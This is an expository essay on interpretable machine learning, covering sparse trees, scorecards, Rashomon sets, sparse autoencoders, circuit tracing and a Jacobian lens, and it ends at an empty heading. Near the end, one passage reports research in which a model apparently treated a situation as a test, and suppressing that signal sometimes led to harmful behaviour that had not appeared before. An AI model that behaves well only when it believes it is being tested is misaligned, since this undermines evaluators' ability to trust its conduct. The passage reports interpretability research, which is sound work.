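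CART can go wrong even with perfect data. For example, a disease might appear only when the soil is either warm and wet or cold and dry, with all four combinations of temperature and moisture equally common. Neither temperature nor moisture alone helps predict the disease, so CART may start with an irrelevant question or stop without asking any, although a tree with four leaves would be right every time.

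Newer programs compare whole trees and choose the one that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf is worth adding only if it prevents mistakes on more than 1 percent of the training cases. According to Rudin, this search now takes seconds or minutes even on large datasets, and some programs can list every sparse tree that does nearly as well as the best one.

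A rule list is a set of rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies decides the case. It is compact, but anyone reading the fifth rule has to remember that the first four did not apply. The rules in a rule set have no order, so a reader can check each one separately.

### A small scorecard

In a scorecard, each fact about a case adds or subtracts a few points, and the total gives the risk. Here is an invented one for loans:

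| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Paid late at least once in the past year | +2 |
| Uses more than 80 percent of the credit limit | +2 |
| Has applied for credit three or more times recently | +1 |
| Has had the same employer for at least five years | −1 |

For a total of s points, the probability of default is 1/(1 + e^(4 − s)). An applicant who has paid late, uses 90 percent of the limit and has kept the same job for ten years gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 points, which gives a default risk of 27 percent. Without the late payment, the total would be 1 and the risk 5 percent. Each point multiplies the odds of default by e, about 2.7, so the two points for paying late multiply them by about 7.4.

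People usually made scorecards by fitting a model with unrestricted weights and rounding them to whole numbers. But if ten facts each have a weight of 0.4, rounding sets all ten weights to zero, even though together the facts are worth four points. Newer programs search directly for the whole-number weights that fit the data best.

Restricting points to whole numbers also helps the learner by making the number of possible cards finite. With 20 yes/no facts and between −5 and 5 points for each, there are 11²⁰ cards. If the bank fixes in advance the cut-off for refusing a loan, the guarantee for finite hypothesis spaces applies. With 10,000 cases, the card with the fewest training errors will on average have an error rate at most 4.9 percentage points above that of the best possible card.

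### Curves, directions and named concepts

The scorecard treats someone who uses 81 percent of their credit limit exactly like someone who uses 99 percent. A generalized additive model (GAM) avoids this by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

In Rudin's example of predicting whether a criminal will reoffend, the risk falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model (GAM) can fit this with a curve, whereas a linear model has to change the score by the same amount for every additional year. Without terms for pairs of features, though, a GAM would miss a disease that depends on soil temperature and moisture together. Caruana's pneumonia model was a GAM with some of these pair terms added.

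A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of an effect in advance. A bank might require that more late payments never lower the estimated risk. The algorithm may then consider only curves that rise or stay flat. The bank has to know the direction of the effect, but not its size. Michael Pazzani and colleagues found that experts accepted rules more readily if the rules respected such constraints, as Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim recount in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019).

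Nobody could read a rule about individual pixels, so photographs need a different kind of model. In a concept bottleneck model, a network first converts a photograph into scores for concepts that people have named, such as "mildew on the upper leaf surface". A second function then predicts the disease from those scores alone. Training penalizes wrong concepts and wrong diagnoses separately. If the second function is a weighted sum, a pathologist can see how much each concept contributed to the diagnosis.

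The first stage is still an opaque network, and somebody has to label the training photographs with concepts as well as diseases. The model also discards any information that the concepts don't cover. Madsen and colleagues explain that some later versions add an unlabelled channel for this information and a penalty that discourages the channel from duplicating the named concepts.

### Breiman's dilemma

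In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Breiman criticized statisticians for starting with the assumption that a simple formula, usually a linear one, described how nature produced the data. He preferred algorithms that only had to predict well, but thought this meant giving up simplicity: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

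His own results supported him. He compared single trees with random forests, which take a vote among many trees. The forests misidentified 3.4 percent of printed letters, and the single trees 12.4 percent. The gap was much smaller for predicting diabetes, where the forests were wrong 24.2 percent of the time and the single trees 25.3 percent.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, objected in a published comment, which Rudin quotes at length. He had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception.

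Rudin thinks it is the norm for tables of noisy data. She argues that Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow, apparently covering only linear models and CART trees. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, but the B was for CART, which doesn't search for the best tree. Computers in 1984 could hardly have done that search.

She also gives an example from her own work, in which her team began trying in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and cable records, some dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities. But power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data and define the problem better. The model's readability therefore led to better accuracy, a benefit that cannot appear in comparisons on a fixed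 dataset.

### Why many good models may include a simple one

With Lesia Semenova and others, Rudin has also developed a theory of why simple models should often do well. It starts from the Rashomon set, which contains every model f in a hypothesis space F that is nearly as good as the best one:

error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + ε

Here ε is a margin that the researcher chooses, such as two percentage points.

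Noise enlarges this set, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that an exact rule determines the right label, but that chance reverses a share q of the labels, with q below one half. A model that follows the rule exactly is then wrong in a share q of cases. A model that departs from the rule in a share a of cases is wrong in a share

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + (1 − 2q)a

so its error is larger by (1 − 2q)a. Without noise, a margin of two points admits only models that depart from the rule in at most 2 percent of cases. If chance reverses 40 percent of the labels, the margin admits models that depart from it in up to 10 percent. With 50 equally common kinds of case, the Rashomon set grows from 51 functions to about 2.4 million.

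Rudin describes another effect that occurs when data are limited. Noise makes a model's error vary more from one sample to the next, so complex models that fit the training data do worse on new cases. A team that sees the poor test scores then switches to a smaller hypothesis space, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good.

A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. Consider the curve y = x + 0.1x² for x between 0 and 1. The straight line y = 1.1x − 0.0125 never differs from it by more than 0.0125, so if the Rashomon set contains every function that close to the curve, it must contain the line. More generally, suppose the set is large enough to contain a ball, meaning every function within some distance of a complex one. If simple functions are spread densely enough, at least one will fall inside the ball. If the set contains several such balls that don't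 overlap, each contains a different simple function.

The argument therefore requires enough noise to make the Rashomon set large, and simple functions that can approximate complex ones well. Rudin limits her claim to noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, one borrower may repay a loan while another with an identical record defaults. Recognizing a chair in a photograph is different because the same photograph always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that large neural networks are superior for images and language, and Breiman's results for letters and diabetes fit her distinction.

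But language fits her theory poorly. The words so far do not determine the next word, so predicting it is a noisy problem by her definition, yet no simple model comes close to the accuracy of a large network. Noise evidently does not guarantee an accurate simple model when simple functions are poor approximations. The effect of limited data should also weaken as data accumulate, because a larger sample averages out the noise. Her theory gives a team good reason to look for a simple model, but no way to know in advance whether an accurate one exists for its data.

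### A comparison from 2026

Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) provide a partial test in *CASHomon Sets*. They trained seven kinds of model on several datasets, with up to 8,000 possible settings for each kind. Then they used a search algorithm to find models whose validation error was at most 5 percent above the error of the best model of any kind. The table shows how many such models the search found for each dataset. "Single trees" includes CART trees and trees from one of the newer programs, and "boosted trees" are sums of many small trees. The table leaves out support vector machines.

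| Dataset | Linear models | Single trees | Neural networks | Boosted trees | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 234 | 0 | 130 | 0 | linear |
| German credit | 61 | 0 | 7 | 154 | linear |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 22 | 52 | 66 | 178 | boosted trees |
| FICO (home loans) | 33 | 10 | 2 | 288 | boosted trees |
| Bike rentals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 346 | boosted trees |
| Car evaluation | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | neural network |
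| Monk 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | neural network |

Linear models qualified on all four datasets about health, credit and crime, and were the best on two of them. People most often want a readable model in these subjects, so the result supports Rudin's argument.

Readable models failed on the last two datasets, which have no noise. Monk 2 is an artificial puzzle in which the answer is "yes" if exactly two of six attributes have their first value. The rule takes one sentence in English, but a tree that tests one attribute at a time needs 41 leaves to express it. The labels for car evaluation came from a small, handwritten rule-based system. A perfectly accurate, readable model therefore exists for both datasets, but not in any of the readable forms tested.

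The test was also stricter for these two datasets. The margin was 5% of the best model's error, and the best network made no errors on Monk 2, so only a perfect model could qualify. Noisy datasets have a wider margin because the best model makes more errors on them.

The bike rental result is harder for Rudin to explain. The problem is noisy, because weather and the calendar do not fully determine how many people rent bikes, yet no linear model or single tree came within 5 percent of the best model. Time of day probably affects rentals differently on working days and weekends, which a linear model cannot represent without an extra term. A GAM with pair terms might have done well, but the researchers did not test any GAMs.

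Single trees did worse than Rudin's account suggests. Of the 52 trees in the table, 33 came from CART and 19 from the newer tree program, which qualified only on COMPAS. Trees might have done better if the researchers had counted right and wrong answers instead of scoring the predicted probabilities, because a tree with few leaves can give only a few different probabilities.

Readable models that perform about equally well can also rely on different features, so reading one doesn't settle which features matter. Ewald and colleagues measured how much each good model for COMPAS relied on each feature, on a scale where the model's most important feature scores 1. In the collection of near-best trees, most trees gave "no prior offences" an importance close to either 0 or 1. Across all the kinds of model, most values lay between 0.25 and 0.6. Someone who reads only one of these trees may conclude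 that a clean record is decisive or that it hardly matters, depending on the tree.

### Giving the rules only some of the cases

A hybrid model uses readable rules for some cases and an opaque model for the rest. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) give an example for COMPAS in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*. Its rules predict that people aged 30 or over with three or fewer prior crimes will not reoffend, and that people between 24 and 30 with more than five will. A random forest makes the prediction for everyone else.

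The model's transparency is the share of cases that its rules decide. Rules can usually handle the clearest cases well, but raising the transparency eventually means giving them cases that the forest predicts better. If the rules match the forest on 60 percent of cases and are ten percentage points less accurate on the rest, having them decide every case lowers overall accuracy by four points. Jabbar Zare and colleagues present hybrids as a way to choose how much accuracy to trade for transparency, and Guidotti and colleagues say that people often face a choice between readable models with limited performance and opaque ones. Neither claim contradicts Rudin, who expects little or no loss only on noisy problems.

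Hybrids can also give some demographic groups readable decisions more often than others, a difference that overall accuracy does not measure. Jabbar Zare and colleagues retrained four hybrid methods on a thousand random resamples of each of three datasets, at ten settings per method, and kept the models that were nearly as accurate as the best. In some of these models, the readable rules decided nearly every case in one group and almost none in another. With one method on COMPAS, the rules were generally less likely to decide the cases of African-American defendants than those of other defendants. The gaps were usually largest when the rules decided between a quarter and three quarters of all cases.

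Whether a person got a readable decision was also largely arbitrary for many people, because equally accurate models treated them differently. When the researchers required the gap between groups to stay within five points during training, the gap on test data shrank considerably and accuracy barely changed.

### Rules that a model of the process can explain

The readable forms described so far limit how a rule looks, but a short rule can still lack a justification. In *Using Qualitative Models to Guide Inductive Learning* (1993), Peter Clark and Stan Matwin limited a rule learner to rules that existing knowledge could explain.

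They wrote that knowledge down as a qualitative model, a diagram of which quantities affect each other and in which direction, without any numbers. For a network of water tanks, the diagram might show that a higher water level in one tank increases its outflow, which raises the level in the next tank. A rule that predicts a high level in the second tank from a high level in the first is then acceptable because it agrees with the diagram, but a rule that predicts a low level is not, even if it fits the training data.

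Clark and Matwin tested this on a network of water tanks and an industrial ore-grinding process. They wanted rules that an engineer could explain, and expected the restriction to make learning faster. To their surprise, it also made the rules more accurate. They expressed the value of the qualitative model as the number of extra training examples needed for the same improvement.

The gain in accuracy makes sense if the diagram is correct, because the restriction mostly removes rules that fit the training cases by luck. If the diagram left out an important influence, the restriction would reduce accuracy instead. The test was also favourable because it used two industrial processes whose physics is well understood. A diagram of pneumonia would have to include the effect of hospital treatment, or it would exclude the rule about asthma without explaining why the records support it.

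### Readable language models

Madsen and colleagues have applied the concept bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model from their company, Guide Labs. All the figures for the model come from Guide Labs.

To label text with concepts, the company first used software to extract hundreds of millions of informal tags from millions of documents and merge them into a single list of concepts. It then trained another model to apply these concepts to more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the concept names are only as reliable as that model's labelling.

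Steerling-8B has a large transformer, a concept module, and a final layer that scores each possible next token. The concept module adds up the contributions of each concept and an unlabelled remainder, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered a token's score. A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the text changes.

The module accounts for 4 percent of the model's 8 billion parameters. To measure how much it reduces performance, the company trained smaller models with and without it, using training budgets that differed by up to a factor of a thousand. It reports that the reduction is small and does not grow with model size. The larger models also predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unlabelled remainder.

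Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of similar-sized open models on average, though those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of readability on accuracy, because part of the gap presumably comes from the difference in training computation, and Steerling-8B also generates text by diffusion, filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The company's smaller models are better evidence because it trained them both with and without the readable design. But their thousandfold range of training computation is not enough to show that the loss in accuracy stays the same in much larger models.

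In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code without naming any concepts in advance. They forced nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed every part of the network not needed for a simple task, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining part was often small enough to follow by hand, and was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary network with a similar loss.

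Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of equal ability. Larger sparse networks offered a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers struggled to keep them readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The two projects lose very different amounts of accuracy, largely because they make different amounts of the computation readable. Steerling-8B shows which concepts contributed to a word, but the transformer that detects those concepts is about as hard to interpret as any other. Gao and colleagues also made the intermediate steps traceable, but only for simple tasks in small networks.

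### Whether readable models help their readers

Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model plausible if people accept it. They point out that people may be able to apply a rule correctly and still not find it convincing. Researchers usually assume that shorter rules are easier both to understand and to accept.

To test plausibility, researchers showed people pairs of learned rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. The rules were about poisonous mushrooms, traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, and film ratings. Participants rated on a five-point scale which rule in each pair seemed more plausible. Across all the experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgments. They did not favor the shorter rules overall, and in two of the four topics they weakly preferred the longer ones.

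The researchers deliberately chose subjects in which participants could understand a rule but not reliably judge whether it was right, so the results show what non-experts find convincing. The researchers relate the preference for longer rules to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it, even though adding a condition to a rule can't make it cover more cases. A bias towards short rules helps an algorithm generalize, but it may make the results slightly less persuasive.

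Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people make better decisions with a readable model. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model had two features for some participants and eight for others. Half of each group could see the model's weights, while the other half saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour must have come from the presentation.

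In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. People with a model made better estimates for ordinary apartments than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

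*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) also casts doubt on the value of having few features. The experiment tested whether people could use explanations of two opaque models' predictions to tell which model was more accurate. The simplest explanation method worked best, but the number of features in the explanation made no measurable difference.

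Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice a mistake. One apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but they corrected the prediction less than participants who didn't see them. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

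Readability may be more useful for inspecting a model than for deciding when to overrule it, which could explain the apparent conflict with the pneumonia project. There, a readable rule revealed a dangerous error to experts who were checking the model itself before anyone used it. The participants here were members of the public who had to judge one apartment after another.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights were better at correcting its mistakes than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that pointed out the apartment's unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

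## Interpreting a model after training, and the knowledge the reader needs

When no readable model is accurate enough, a team can train an opaque one and look for an explanation afterwards. Finding the explanation is a second problem of learning from examples, in which the data are the model's answers and its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. The explanation method has its own hypothesis space, such as small decision trees, and like any learner it needs a bias to choose among explanations that fit equally well. But the team can run the model on as many new inputs as it likes, and can measure or change anything inside it.

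### Growing a tree from a network's answers

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes Trepan, a program that approximates a network with a decision tree. Trepan first replaces the true labels of the training cases with the network's predictions, because the tree should describe the network even where the network is wrong. It then grows the tree from the root down.

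Ordinary tree programs soon run short of data. If each question splits the cases evenly, 300 patients leave only about nine per branch after five questions. Trepan avoids this by generating more cases. For a branch that contains patients over 60 with chest pain, it creates patients who meet both conditions, draws their other values from distributions estimated on the training data, and runs the network on them. In most of Craven's experiments, it used at least 10,000 cases for every decision about a branch.

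Trepan chooses which branch to extend next by multiplying the share of cases that reach each branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. It would extend a branch that 30 percent of cases reach, with disagreement on 10 percent of them (a score of 0.03), before one that 5 percent reach, with disagreement on 40 percent (0.02). Craven wanted a small tree to match the network where cases are common, since it might not be able to match it everywhere. This is a sensible bias for a summary, but it gives low priority to rare cases.

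Craven tested Trepan on six classification tasks and compared it with C4.5, a widely used program that builds decision trees directly from the data. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the Trepan tree and the network give the same answer.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Trepan tree's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | Trepan tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 93.1% | 90.4% | 94.1% |
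| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 83.2% | 74.6% | 96.0% |
| Placing stress in English words | 87.2% | 83.9% | 80.9% | 91.0% |
| Finding promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.4% | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| Diagnosing telephone faults | 65.3% | 63.3% | 60.7% | 89.3% |
| Predicting politicians' parties from their votes | 92.2% | 91.3% | 89.7% | 96.8% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, probably because the network had already smoothed out some of the noise in the data and could label any number of new cases. The trees averaged between 9 and 26 questions, but some were long because a single question can test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. Trepan's trees for promoters contained about 105 references to features on average, compared with 7 for C4.5's.

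### What 95 percent fidelity can leave out

Suppose a network diagnoses 10,000 patients and gets 500 wrong, and a tree gives the same diagnosis as the network for 9,500 of the patients. The tree's fidelity is 95 percent regardless of which 500 patients they disagree on. If they disagree on exactly the patients the network got wrong, the tree is right about every patient, and a doctor who reads it to look for dangerous rules will find none, despite the network's 500 errors. If they disagree only on other patients, the tree reproduces all of the network's mistakes.

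Craven's averages show that this can matter in practice. When the answer is yes or no and the tree and the network differ, exactly one of them is right. On protein-coding DNA they differed in 5.9 percent of cases, and the network was more accurate by one percentage point, so the network alone was right in 3.45 percent of cases and the tree alone in 2.45 percent. The network was also wrong in 5.9 percent of cases overall, so the tree failed to reproduce about 42 percent of the network's mistakes. On heart disease, where fidelity was only slightly higher, it failed to reproduce about 9 percent of them.

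Low fidelity can also be less serious than it looks. Craven applied Trepan to a network that other researchers had trained to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A tree with five questions matched the network's forecast of "up" or "down" on only about 80 percent of days. But over the 216 test days, trading on the tree's forecasts would have produced nearly the same profit curve as trading on the network's. Most of the network's forecasts were near zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down", and the tree followed the larger forecasts better.

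A change in the mix of cases can expose what an explanation leaves out. Suppose a tree differs from the network for every patient in a group that makes up 5 percent of patients, and for no one else. Its fidelity is 95 percent. If a fifth of the patients then come from that group alone and the rest arrive as before, fidelity falls to 76 percent. Li proves a related result. When an explanation is systematically wrong in some region, a shift towards that region raises its error by a predictable amount, while an accurate model's error may barely rise. He concludes that no single simplified explanation can stay valid under every change, because anything simpler than a model must differ from it somewhere. This conclusion is too general, because a model can be far more complicated than the function it computes, as the networks that learned modular addition show.

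### Sparse autoencoders

Even a tree with perfect fidelity would not show how the network gets its answers, since very different procedures can produce the same answers. Researchers examine the network's activations to find out how it does. Looking at individual units rarely helps, because networks spread each feature over many units.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations, x, as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list. The weights form a second list, z, whose entries researchers call latents. Adding up the directions with these weights gives a reconstruction, x′. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing z, to minimize

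|x − x′|² + c·|z|₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values in z, weighted by c. Many versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used 64 latents for every activation and set k to 32. A list of 4,096 activations then has 262,144 latents, of which all but 32 are zero.

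With more directions than activations, the same x has many exact reconstructions, and the penalty determines which one the autoencoder uses. For example, suppose x = (0.71, 0.71) and the three available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can use 0.71 of each of the first two, for a penalty of 1.42c, or 1 of the third, for a penalty of c, so training favours the third. If the first direction means "red", the second means "triangle", and the network handles colour and shape separately, the autoencoder will represent a red triangle with a single feature that the network never uses as a unit.

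The method therefore assumes that the network represents each concept as a direction, that it adds these directions together, and that only a few are active at once. The last assumption is plausible for language, where most concepts come up rarely. Heap and colleagues doubt that it holds equally well for board games, where a useful concept such as a knight fork may not be rare.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application of sparse autoencoders to language models. The latents have no names after training, and there are far too many to name by hand. Researchers usually collect the passages on which a latent is most active and have another language model write a description. To check the description, they mark words in other passages and have a language model judge from the description whether the latent is active on those words.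 The descriptions come from a model trained on human writing, which can only describe a pattern in terms that people already use.

### Random networks and random seeds

Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote and checked the descriptions.

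In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the randomized models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The reconstructions were often similar in quality too. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every word. The descriptions then scored close to chance, as expected.

One likely reason is that a random network still passes on much of its input. If the word "river" always enters as the same vector, it leaves a recognizable trace in later layers, and an autoencoder can find a latent for "river". Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomized models it generally stayed low, because many latents responded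 to only one or a few words.

The result therefore shows a failure of the usual scores more than of autoencoders. Heap and colleagues themselves note that an autoencoder may be correctly describing the simple computation that a random network does. They also cite earlier work on one-layer language models and chess games in which trained and random networks gave clearly different results. They recommend that researchers always compare their results with a randomized network, and measure how abstract the features are.

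The features also depend on chance, so the explanation is underspecified, as the model is. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. In autoencoders with 131,000 latents, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. Autoencoders trained with the |z|₁ penalty were more stable than those that keep the k largest latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break up the activations, but not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

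### Whether the features are useful

An explanation that is not unique could still be good enough for practical use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a language model's activations. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations fit to labelled examples.

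The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request it had not been trained on. Classifiers built on a few autoencoder latents could fit the training examples but did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds of request. If "harmful intent" were one of the model's features and the autoencoder had isolated it, these classifiers would more likely have done better than the probe on unfamiliar requests, since a classifier using the right feature should have fewer ways to fail. The team moved most of its effort to other methods.

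Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that such tests measure the wrong thing. Fitting a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it. An autoencoder needs neither, so people can use it to find candidate patterns that nobody had thought of, then check them by other means. The DeepMind team also thought autoencoders could still help with exploration. This is a fair defence, but it abandons the claim that the latents are the network's own units of computation. A successful probe does not establish that it has found such a unit either because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, it can detect information in the activations that the model does not use.

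### Tracing a computation

A list of features does not explain how one leads to another. Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), are an attempt to show this for a single prompt. The researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict the output of part of each layer using sparse features, then substitute it for that part. A feature's contribution to a later one is then its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, so an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5. The graph has an arrow for each large contribution.

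Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The "Texas" features and features for "capital" together raise the score of "Austin". Researchers can test this chain by replacing the "Texas" features with those for another state and checking whether the answer changes to that state's capital.

The substitute network only approximates the original model. The best one in *Circuit Tracing* chose the same next word as the original about half the time, so for each prompt the researchers add the missing part back as unlabelled nodes. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph cannot show why the model attended to particular earlier words. The same group reported that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

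Several graphs may also be equally good. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's standards can single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One such function is "A or B, but not both". A network could compute it as "A or B" combined with "not both", or as "A without B" combined with "B without A". Both methods always give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

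In every case, they found more than one acceptable explanation. Different parts of the same network could each reproduce its behaviour, and the same part could have several interpretations. They also started from an algorithm and looked for it inside the network. Several algorithms passed the standard test, which is to change an internal value and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the network.

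Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses: accepting that explanations need not be unique, as long as they predict what the network will do and let people control it, or requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test at once. The first is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a particular error. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a network will remain safe in new conditions, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may predict different things elsewhere. Large networks have richer behaviour, which rules out more explanations, but they also have far more parts in which to find one, so it is unclear how far the result applies to them.

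### Reading a model in its own vocabulary

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that avoids having a second model guess what a feature means. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations alters the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, which gives a single matrix, J. To read an activation h, they compute

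scores = W·J·h

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for each word in its vocabulary. (They also rescale J·h before applying W.) The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, sooner or later. Averaging matters because an activation might raise the score of "Paris" in one prompt and lower it in another for reasons specific to those prompts. Such effects cancel out, and the consistent ones remain.

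When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done" as it did so, though neither appeared in the prompt or the output. The researchers also changed the activations to test whether such words affect the model's output. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers suppressed all activity of this type, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

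These interventions are stronger evidence than a good description score, because a random network could not pass them. The labels are also less arbitrary, since they come from each direction's effect on what the model writes. But the lens has a narrow hypothesis space, because in its basic form it can only detect concepts that correspond to a single token. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it misses most of the model's features. Gurnee and colleagues say it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

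People still have to interpret the words. In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers took to mean that the model was treating the situation as a test. Suppressing the directions for those words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before, which supports their reading. The researchers could not have inferred much from either word without some idea of what a safety test is and how a model might respond to one.

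### Equations without an explanation

A lens that outputs words cannot show a concept that has no word. Scientists who hope to learn something new from a model face the same difficulty, even when the model gives them a short equation.

The best-known method for extracting such equations is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz published in 2016. The user measures some quantities over time, estimates how fast each one is changing, and lists terms that might appear in the equation. SINDy fits the rate of change as a weighted sum of those terms, deletes the terms with small weights, and repeats until only a few remain. If there are three quantities and the user lists every product of up to five factors, each equation has 56 possible terms, or 168 across all three equations. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air currents often used as a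 test, contain only 7 of them.

Rowan and Doostan, who reject brevity as a test of interpretability, imagine using SINDy on a substance that is moving and reacting, such as a pollutant in a river. If c is its concentration at position x and time t, the method might return

∂c/∂t = −λ₁·∂c/∂x + λ₂·∂²c/∂x² + λ₃·c − λ₄·|∂c/∂x|·c

An engineer will recognize the first three terms on the right, which describe the current carrying the substance along, the substance spreading out, and a reaction producing more of it. The fourth term reduces the concentration fastest where it is high and changes sharply from place to place. This term is as short as the others and may predict new data well, but nobody knows of a process that would produce it.

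Rowan and Doostan argue against rejecting the term as unphysical, because a scientist who accepts only familiar terms has ruled out discovery in advance. If a SINDy user lists only known mechanisms as candidate terms, people will always be able to explain the resulting equation, but it can only show which of those mechanisms are present. A broader list can produce something new, but there may be no explanation for it.

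Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model in the physical sciences is interpretable if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills an empirical gap in a model derived from them. Kepler had published his laws of planetary motion by 1619. They were short and accurate, but he did not know why they held. By this definition, they became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them from his laws of motion and gravity. The basic principles can never be interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from. Rowan and Doostan conclude that interpretable discovery is limited to work within an existing theory.

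Part of this conclusion follows from the definition and has little to do with machine learning. Newton's law of gravity was not interpretable in this sense either. Christiaan Huygens, a leading physicist of the time, found gravitational attraction absurd, and later scientists accepted it largely because they got used to using it. Kepler's case also shows that the limit may be temporary. Rowan and Doostan agree that short equations are worth looking for, since a later theory is more likely to yield a short equation than to yield the formula inside a neural network.

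Under Rowan and Doostan's definition, a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material is interpretable even if it is a large neural network, because engineers know what the energy is and where it belongs in the theory. But an engineer who cannot tell from the formula how the energy changes as the material stretches understands only the formula's role in the theory. To understand how the energy changes, a reader needs a formula simple enough to follow as well as a theory to connect it to.

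### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

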